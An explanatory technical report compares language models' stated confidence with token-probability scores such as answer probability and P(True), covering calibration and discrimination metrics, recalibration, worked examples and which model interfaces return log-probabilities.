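# Stated confidence and token probabilities when language models judge their own answers

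## The confidence scores and how they are judged

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number that expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. The two main ways to get this number are to ask the model, which then writes something like "85%", and to compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a good score lets a reader, or a program that acts on the answer, treat doubtful answers differently. Developers seldom publish evidence on how good the scores are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included a measure of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

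A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities often differ for the same answer, and studies disagree about which is more trustworthy. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers take the measurements, as Kim and Kang (2026) showed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* by scoring identical answers in several ways. It therefore helps to define each measure exactly before comparing them.

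### Next tokens, base models and chat

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a raw value, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that token $k$ comes next, called its token probability. Software usually reports the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability. To write a reply, the model picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

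Training usually begins by teaching a model only to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. When given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then turn most base models into assistants by training them further on example dialogues and on human or automatic preferences between replies. This stage is chat tuning, which many papers call instruction tuning or post-training.

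*Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains that the tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A conversation reaches the model as one long string, in which special marker tokens show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The chat template is the rule for placing those markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and performance drops drastically if a programmer supplies the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

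The effects of chat tuning and the chat template can be separated by giving a tuned model plain text without the template's markers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used this method to tell the effect of the training from the effect of the format. Both affect confidence scores. Every token probability depends on the text before the token, which Kim and Kang call the scoring context. The same answer can have a quite different probability after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence estimate.

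### One answer, three scores

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use one subtraction to illustrate the possible scores for a model's confidence in its answer. The question is 952 − 55, and the language model GPT-3 correctly answers 897.

The answer probability comes from the tokens of "897" themselves. If the answer is a single token, the researcher just reads off its probability. For an answer made up of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$ after a context $c$, the probabilities multiply:

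$$\Pr(a_1 \dots a_T \mid c) = \Pr(a_1 \mid c) \times \Pr(a_2 \mid c, a_1) \times \dots \times \Pr(a_T \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the context and the part of the answer already written. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71, so two papers can report very different "token confidence" for the same text. Researchers can also estimate the answer probability without looking at tokens, by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If it answers 897 in fourteen of twenty tries, the estimate is 0.7.

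The answer probability, however it is computed, is the probability of a particular string of text. Lin and colleagues point out that a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each wording, even if the model gives little probability to any other claim. Summing over the paraphrases works for short answers, but a complex claim has too many to list. Questions with several right answers cause the same problem. For example, one of Lin and colleagues' questions asks for any prime number below 208. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 46 correct answers would give each about 0.02 and never be wrong. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem because the options are in the prompt and the answer is one letter.

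P(True) avoids this problem by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first took an answer from the model. They then put the question and that answer in a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of the token for (A). For the sum, the prompt would present 897 and the score would be the probability of (A). Lin and colleagues used almost the same quantity under the name "indirect logit". Each proposed answer is scored separately, so alternative answers and wordings no longer split the probability, and all 46 primes could score 0.99. The model now has to assess an answer as well as produce one, which takes a second pass, and the results vary a good deal with the prompt.

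Stated confidence is whatever the model writes when the prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct. In the illustration, GPT-3 writes "61%" or, in another version, "Medium". The 61% has no fixed relation to the probability that the model would produce the token "61" at that point, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers must convert words such as "Medium" to numbers before scoring them, and they can choose how. Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to give these estimates, divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and used the midpoints, which makes "low" 0.3. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense spaced seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, which makes "low" 0.17.

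Stated confidence needs only the model's written output. P(True) and the usual form of answer probability need token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but a commercial provider may withhold them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a since-archived programming guide, describes an interface that returned the log-probability of each token the model wrote, plus those of up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. These are enough to score an answer the model has just written, and usually enough to compute P(True). They don't give the probability of an answer the user supplies, because they cover only tokens the model wrote.

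Log-probabilities are less available for newer models. Microsoft's documentation lists them as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts, up to GPT-5.5. These models generate a long hidden chain of reasoning before they reply. The restriction may not be quite that strict, since a user's report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting log-probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, though not when the output had to follow a fixed data format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. This layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty. With such models, the practical choice is between stated confidence and repeated sampling, which requires one call per sample.

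### Calibration and discrimination

To judge any of these scores, a researcher needs the confidence $\hat p_i$ for each answer and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Arithmetic answers are easy to label. Trivia answers need a rule for which spellings and phrasings count as correct. Long free-form answers have no agreed definition of correctness, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard as the main open problem in the field.

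A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, with $Y$ the true answer, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $\hat P$ its confidence,

$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

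Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A score can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, makes the same distinction with the terms "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction".

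Three measures recur throughout the literature. The expected calibration error, or ECE, approximates the definition of calibration on a finite sample. The researcher sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

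The constant score of 0.7 gets exactly zero, which is a perfect result. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this weakness in the measure as its reason for also reporting a measure of discrimination.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

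A lower Brier score is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. It also depends on how hard the questions are, because a model that fails nearly every question can get a low Brier score by giving every answer low confidence. Kadavath and colleagues warn of this for their results on a set of school mathematics problems.

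The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be their scores:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second term, which some papers leave out of the formula, gives half credit for ties. *REHEARSE* (2025), a study of stated confidence, gets the same effect by giving tied answers the average of their ranks. Ties matter a great deal for stated confidence, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers, but hardly at all for token probabilities, which are almost never equal.

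### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Each answer has both a stated confidence and an answer probability. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Value | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Answer probability | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
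| Answer probability | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

With one bin for each value, the ECE of the stated score is 0.8 × |0.625 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.26 + 0.06 = 0.32. The ECE of the answer probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.20 + 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.34. The stated score is slightly better by this measure, but it is far too high, while the answer probability is mostly too low.

The Brier score reverses the order, putting the answer probability ahead. The stated score's squared errors add up to 3.40, of which 2.71 comes from the three wrong answers at 0.95, and their mean is 0.34. The answer probability's squared errors add up to 2.10, for a mean of 0.21. The gap is much larger in AUROC. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The stated score is higher for the right answer in 5 pairs, lower in 3 and tied in 16, so its AUROC is (5 +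 8)/24 = 0.54, hardly above chance. The answer probability is higher for the right answer in 22 pairs and tied in 2, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

For anyone who wants to act only on the safest answers, the four with the highest answer probability are all right. The stated score can't be used to pick out four, because eight answers share the top value, and three of those eight are wrong.

The narrow ECE result also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose we replace the one bin per value with two equal-width bins, one up to and including 0.5 and one above. All ten stated scores then fall in the upper bin, with an average of 0.92 against an accuracy of 0.6, so their ECE stays at 0.32. All ten answer probabilities fall in the lower bin, with an average of 0.32, and their ECE drops to 0.28 because the overconfident answers at 0.1 now cancel part of the underconfidence of the rest. The answer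 probability now does better on ECE too, although no answer or score has changed. Published studies calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense count the confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question, while others count only the confidence in the chosen option. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they were calculated the same way.

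### Recalibration

A score that is consistently too high or too low can still be useful if it is recalibrated. Recalibration uses answers with known labels to fit a function that maps each raw score to the accuracy observed at that score. The simplest version, histogram binning, replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy. In the example, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.625 and a stated 0.80 becomes 0.50, while answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0.67 and 0.

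| Measure | Stated, raw | Stated, recalibrated | Answer probability, raw | Answer probability, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.32 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Brier | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

ECE falls to zero for both scores and no longer tells them apart. AUROC does not move, because in both cases accuracy rises with the raw score and the mapping keeps the answers in order. (If a lower bin had happened to be more accurate than a higher one, histogram binning would have swapped them and changed the AUROC.) The Brier score improves for both, and the reason lies in how it breaks down. With one bin for each value,

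$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Recalibration removes the first sum, the miscalibration, which was 0.10 for the stated confidence and 0.14 for the answer probability, but leaves the second unchanged. The stated confidence then scores 0.2375, almost the same as the 0.24 that a constant 0.6 on every answer would have scored. Even after recalibration, the stated confidence in this example carries almost no information about which answers are correct.

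Something similar happens with real models. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, before any answer exists, whether a model would get a question right. Trained on trivia alone and tested on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. When they trained it on arithmetic and other tasks as well, the AUROC rose only to 0.987, but the Brier score fell to 0.042. The classifier already ranked questions well, and the extra training mostly corrected the scale of its scores.

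Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it does not show whether the confidence scores mean anything. That is fair for someone who sees a score and cannot correct it. AUROC matters more to an organisation with a few hundred labelled answers, which can correct the scale itself but cannot create a missing ranking by doing so.

The zeros in the table make both scores look better than they are, because the same ten answers served for both fitting and testing. The mapping turns 0.5 into certainty based on four right answers, but a wrong answer at 0.5 will eventually turn up. The figure of 0.50 for a stated 80% rests on only two answers. Recalibration has to fit the mapping on one set of labelled answers and measure it on another. Researchers often use smoother functions with few parameters, which are less sensitive to chance patterns in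 a small sample. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters to the logit, and temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single fitted constant. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their image and document classification data.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the answers used for fitting come from the same distribution as the answers scored later, which is often untrue in practice. Lin and colleagues fitted the simplest possible correction, one constant confidence for every answer, on addition and subtraction problems. That constant differed from GPT-3's actual accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on multiplication and division, and by 31 points on questions with several correct answers, which were much easier for GPT-3.

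## Getting a score from token probabilities

An answer usually has several tokens, each with its own probability, so getting one score requires a rule for combining them. For example, a model might give the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | √(0.8 × 0.5) | 0.63 |
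| Arithmetic mean | (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.65 |
| First token only | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The product of the two token probabilities is the probability that the model's reply begins with this answer. Multiplying it by the probability of the marker that ends the reply gives the probability that the reply contains nothing else. The first-token score is the probability that the reply begins with the first token, whatever follows. The two means are convenient summaries of the token probabilities, but neither is the probability of the whole answer.

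The product of an answer's token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer. Kadavath and colleagues considered summing the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which is equivalent to taking the product. They decided against it because harder programming problems naturally need longer solutions, so the total would partly measure length. They averaged the negative log-probabilities instead, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities.

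The geometric mean has the opposite fault, because near-certain tokens raise it. Suppose one model has "Washington" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.5, while another splits the word in two and gives the first piece 0.5 and the second piece 1. The product is 0.5 for both, but the geometric mean is 0.5 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. The effect grows in full sentences. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a birth year has 0.1, the product is 0.09, the geometric mean 0.79 and the arithmetic mean 0.90. A reader who cares about the year would do better to score the year alone.

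Using only the first token's probability avoids the length problem, but it works only if that token identifies the answer. A probability of 0.8 for "George" includes the probability of both George Washington and George Bush.

### Option letters

In a multiple-choice question the first token does settle the answer, provided the model replies with a letter. The researcher reads the probabilities of the option letters, ignores every other token and rescales the letters to add up to one:

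$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \exp(z_j)} = \frac{p_k}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

Applying a softmax to the answer letters' logits alone gives the same scores as dividing each letter's probability by the sum of the letters' probabilities, because the full softmax divides every letter's exponentiated logit by the same number. Log-probabilities are therefore enough to compute the scores. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 goes to words such as "The", the score for A is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67.

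Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated in this format on BIG Bench, a broad collection of test tasks. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. The score is relative to the options given, so a model can rank four options sensibly without assessing whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely.

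### Repeated samples

Repeated sampling estimates the probability $p$ of an answer as the share of $N$ replies that agree with it. The standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so an estimate of 0.70 from twenty samples has a standard error of about 0.10, and halving it takes eighty samples. The sampling temperature should be 1, because a lower temperature favors the likeliest tokens and inflates the agreement.

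If the model writes out its reasoning first, sampling measures something different from the token probabilities of one reply. With $q$ for the question, $r$ for a piece of reasoning and $a$ for the answer,

$$\Pr(a \mid q) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q)\,\Pr(a \mid q, r).$$

The token probabilities of the final answer in one reply give only $\Pr(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $q$ and the reasoning $r$ in that reply. Suppose six in ten replies end at 12 and the rest at 15. The final number may have a probability of 0.99 in every reply, even though the model answers 12 only 60% of the time.

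Agreement between sampled answers is a weaker signal for questions with many good answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 samples per question and measured how widely the answers spread. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, this spread predicted success less well for larger models, because they often wrote several different correct programs.

### Paraphrases

Different wordings of one claim split its probability, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose a model asked for the first president of the United States assigns these probabilities (the figures are invented):

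| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "George Washington" | 0.45 |
| "Washington" | 0.30 |
| "General Washington" | 0.05 |
| "John Adams" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

The likeliest string has 0.45, which looks like serious doubt, but 0.80 of the probability is on the same man. Researchers call this surface-form competition. The remedy is to decide which strings $w$ mean the same as the answer $a$ and add up their probabilities:

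$$\Pr(\text{claim } a \mid q) = \sum_{w \,:\, \text{meaning}(w) = a} \Pr(w \mid q)$$

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) defines the "unexpressed mass" as the probability outside the listed meanings, which is 0.08 here. Dropping it and rescaling raises Washington's score from 0.80 to 0.80/0.92 = 0.87, so a paper needs to state whether it rescaled.

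Grouping strings by meaning is easy when the answer is a president's name, but hard for other kinds of answers. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which group a reply like "probably heads" belongs in, and point out that a longer reply may contain several claims. With repeated sampling, researchers don't have to list the wordings in advance, but someone still has to judge which replies agree. The paraphrase problem is also why Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial for a model to see the answer options before choosing one.

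### P(True) in the 2022 experiments

P(True) applies the option-letter method to open questions. Kadavath and colleagues' True/False prompt puts the model's reply under the label "Proposed Answer" and ends where the letter (A) or (B) should come.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The first check paired multiple-choice questions with their correct option and a random wrong one. The 52-billion model was well calibrated at telling correct options from wrong ones, except for some overconfidence at the extremes.

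They then had the models judge their own replies on five tasks: trivia (TriviaQA), supplying a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). This was harder because a model's own wrong answer is necessarily one that it treated as plausible. Models of every size could more easily classify replies from smaller models. Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, whether the reply was right or wrong, though the 52-billion-parameter model still gave visibly higher scores to correct replies. The researchers call this condition zero-shot, although their fixed prompt contained six general examples. It was the first prompt they tried, and they did not refine it.

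Two changes helped. The first was to put twenty solved examples from the same task before the question. This improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the examples mainly taught the model what scale to use. The examples came from the test set with their correct labels, so this method, like recalibration, requires someone to label answers from the task first.

The second change was to show the model five of its own replies to the question before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The replies are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. The gain was clear on the short-answer tasks and smaller on HumanEval and GSM8K, where answers are long. The likely reason is that the list shows how often an answer recurs, which makes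 the score partly a measure of agreement among the replies. This helps less with long answers because, for example, two long programs seldom match word for word even if both work.

With both changes together, P(True) had its best Brier score on every task. Replies with P(True) above 0.5 were considerably more accurate than the model's replies overall, and the gap widened with model size. The researchers used base models for these tests and expected tuned assistants to be less well calibrated, though a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the calibration of the tuned model they tried.

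### Why the best guess can have a probability of 1

Every form of answer probability measures how likely the model is to give an answer. Wagner and Abend argue that this need not equal the chance that the answer is right, even for an ideal model. In their example, a model has to guess the next toss of a coin that favours heads. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that guesses heads 60% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while one that always guesses heads is right in 60%. A model that maximizes accuracy should therefore answer "heads" with probability 1, although that answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. The same reasoning applies to a disputed birth date, where the best policy is to give the most likely date every time, however weak the evidence for it.

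On this view, researchers should expect the token probabilities of tuned models to be overconfident. Wagner and Abend call it a category error to treat the gap as a failure of calibration. They recommend asking the model to write its probability in the reply. If the model correctly estimates that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, "60% heads" is the accurate reply, so rewarding accuracy no longer pushes the number towards 100%. They concede that current models do this imperfectly.

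The argument applies to the product, the means, the first token and the option letters, and equally to repeated sampling, which estimates the same distribution by counting. It also applies indirectly to P(True), because choosing between "True" and "False" is itself a guess. A model that maximizes accuracy on that choice should put nearly all its probability on "True" for any answer that is more likely than not to be correct. Stated confidence is the only score in this report that the argument doesn't apply to.

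How much this matters depends on training. A base model learns to match the frequencies in its training text, and text that follows a question often comes from someone who knew the answer, as in an exam key, so matching the text comes close to matching the truth. Wagner and Abend allow for this case, and it would explain why Kadavath and colleagues found the probabilities of option letters so well calibrated in base models. In tuned models, the reward for good replies favours the single best one, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some spread in the probabilities may therefore remain, and a score that is too high everywhere can still rank answers.

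### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Experiments on current open models show how much spread remains. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared scores from a single pass through the model with scores that need extra passes, using mathematical problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) gives the full figures for what appears to be the same study. It tested five tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the easier SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final number.

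The single-pass scores were arithmetic and geometric means, taken either over the whole response or over the final number alone. One extra-pass score was P(True), rescaled so that "True" and "False" add up to one. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how far the probabilities for the final number move. The reasoning stays fixed. With $P_t$ for the next-token distribution on pass $t$ of $T$, $\bar P$ for their average and $H$ for entropy (the spread of a distribution), the disagreement at each token is

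$$H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t).$$

The confidence is one minus this disagreement, limited to the range 0 to 1 and averaged over the tokens of the final number. The table gives the ECE for two of the models, and lower is better.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of the model* | *82.4%* | *35.0%* | *93.8%* | *70.1%* |
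| Arithmetic mean, whole response | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.035 | 0.266 |
| Geometric mean, whole response | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.028 | 0.256 |
| Arithmetic mean, final number | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| P(True), new prompt | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.062 | 0.285 |
| P(True), same conversation | 0.030 | 0.465 | 0.062 | 0.287 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.061 | 0.188 |

Scores based only on the token probabilities of the final number were poorly calibrated. For both Qwen models, on all three problem sets, their ECE matched the model's error rate to within 0.001, as it would if every answer scored about 1. This result would follow from Wagner and Abend's argument, but it could also be explained more simply: the final number mostly copies the last line of the reasoning, so it has a high probability even when the reasoning is wrong.

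For all fifteen combinations of model and problem set, the arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the final number. Ma and colleagues traced the advantage to many small differences. Average token probability starts out the same for correct and incorrect responses, then diverges between the two as the reasoning goes on. The geometric mean often did even better on GSMHard, probably because it is more sensitive to a single improbable step.

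Part of this success, though, comes from the score's average being close to Llama's accuracy on GSM8K. The ECE of 0.053 there puts average confidence between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, an ECE of 0.457 at 35% accuracy implies an average of about 0.81 if the score was too high throughout. Accuracy fell by more than half, but average confidence hardly changed. Even on GSM8K, the Brier score was 0.131, against 0.145 for using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer. The score for the final number had a Brier score of 0.134 after recalibration, so most of the difference between the two confidence scores was scale.

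P(True) usually did better than the final-number score, but it requires the model to read the question and response again. Ma and colleagues also tried asking the True/False question at the end of the original conversation, which cut the extra tokens the model had to process by 88% on average. The ECE was equal or lower in ten of fifteen cases. It was higher on all three problem sets for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, and rose from 0.333 to 0.465 for the larger Llama on GSMHard.

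Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers chose the dropout rate for each model and problem set using 100 labelled examples. The choice matters a lot. For the larger Llama on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the ECE on those examples from 0.159 to 0.510. The method also needs about five passes and access to the model's weights.

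Recalibration brought most scores close to actual accuracy, often with as few as fifty labelled answers. The more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits any mapping that never falls as the raw score rises. It cut the larger Llama's ECE for the final number on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.019. That recalibrated score matched average accuracy but was useless for picking out errors. Its Brier score was 0.059, slightly worse than the 0.058 from giving every answer a constant 0.938.

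The mappings did not transfer reliably between datasets or models. One fitted to Llama on GSM8K lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying Qwen's GSM8K mapping to Llama on the same problems raised Llama's ECE by 0.458. Ma and colleagues advise collecting labelled answers from the same model and at the same difficulty.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities

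Commercial interfaces return much less than a model's weights provide, and the newest models tend to return least.

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, whose list of models includes GPT-6 Astra, still documents an option to request log-probabilities for each token of the visible reply, with up to twenty alternatives per position. The page notes that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, and links to a separate guide for the restrictions. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series, which states that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

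Google, by contrast, announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) that Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. But according to *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later post on Google's developer forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older 2.5 Flash does. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reports that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model did not support the feature.

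Where an interface returns log-probabilities, twenty alternatives per token are normally enough for option letters and P(True). If the reasoning is hidden, the log-probabilities are not enough for whole-response scores, because OpenAI's cover only the message text.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can still estimate both P(True) and the answer probability. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 replies per request and charges for all the tokens it generates. Anthropic's compatibility layer for Claude models returns no log-probabilities and allows only one reply per request. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1, but repeated sampling should use a temperature of 1 anyway.

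## Getting the model to state its confidence

To get a stated confidence, a researcher asks for a rating in the prompt, and a program finds the rating in the reply and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The results depend on the rating format and suffer from current models' tendency to choose from a few high, round numbers.

### Formats for the rating

Researchers usually ask the model for a percentage. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts the model, after it has answered, for an integer from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. The prompt explains that 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 means certainty. A probability such as 0.85 carries the same information as 85%. A digit from 0 to 9, which researchers divide by 9, has the advantage of fitting into one token.

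The model can also pick a phrase from a fixed list. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt gives a probability range for each. "Very good chance" covers 0.7 to 0.8, so a researcher could score it as 0.75.

The prompt has to be strict enough about format for a program to read the reply. In pilot runs for *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), about 8% of replies contained a non-integer or a range such as "85–90" unless the prompt demanded an integer.

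The instruction also has to suit the point in the conversation where the model reads it. The ten-phrase prompt was written for a second step, in which the model only rates an answer it has already given. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put the same instruction in the system prompt, before the question, and tested it on seven small chat models. Five of them got less than 5% of trivia questions right, although models had scored 59% to 76% when asked for a percentage. The models may have skipped the question because the instruction refers to "the answer above" and there was no answer yet.

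### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues believed their 2022 experiment was the first in which a language model expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They expected GPT-3 to need training for this, because its abilities differed from people's and copying the confidence of human writers would not work. GPT-3 outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7.

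The researchers wrote a program that generates 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, each split into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way numbers are written. For every addition and subtraction sub-task, they drew 100 questions and recorded GPT-3's answers, which gave about 10,000 items. They used GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task as the confidence label for all its items. If GPT-3 got 44 of the 100 questions right, all 100 answers received the label "44%", including the wrong ones. Finally, they fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to write the label after the question and answer. The answers stayed fixed, so only the stated confidence could change.

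These labels are crude because an easy question in a hard sub-task gets too low a number. The researchers therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when more training no longer improved predictions for individual answers.

The model was tested on two kinds of question it had not seen in training. The first kind had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%, against 21% on the training questions, so the model had to give much higher confidence ratings to be well calibrated. The second kind covered multiplication, division and related problems. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the Brier score times 100, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of equal size. Lower is better for both.

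| Score | Several right answers: squared error | Gap | Multiplication and division: squared error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number, trained | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated as a word, trained | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| True/false score, trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| One constant for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

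Stated numbers were clearly best on questions with several right answers, where the answer probability is split among those answers. On multiplication and division, they did worse than both scores based on token probabilities and no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

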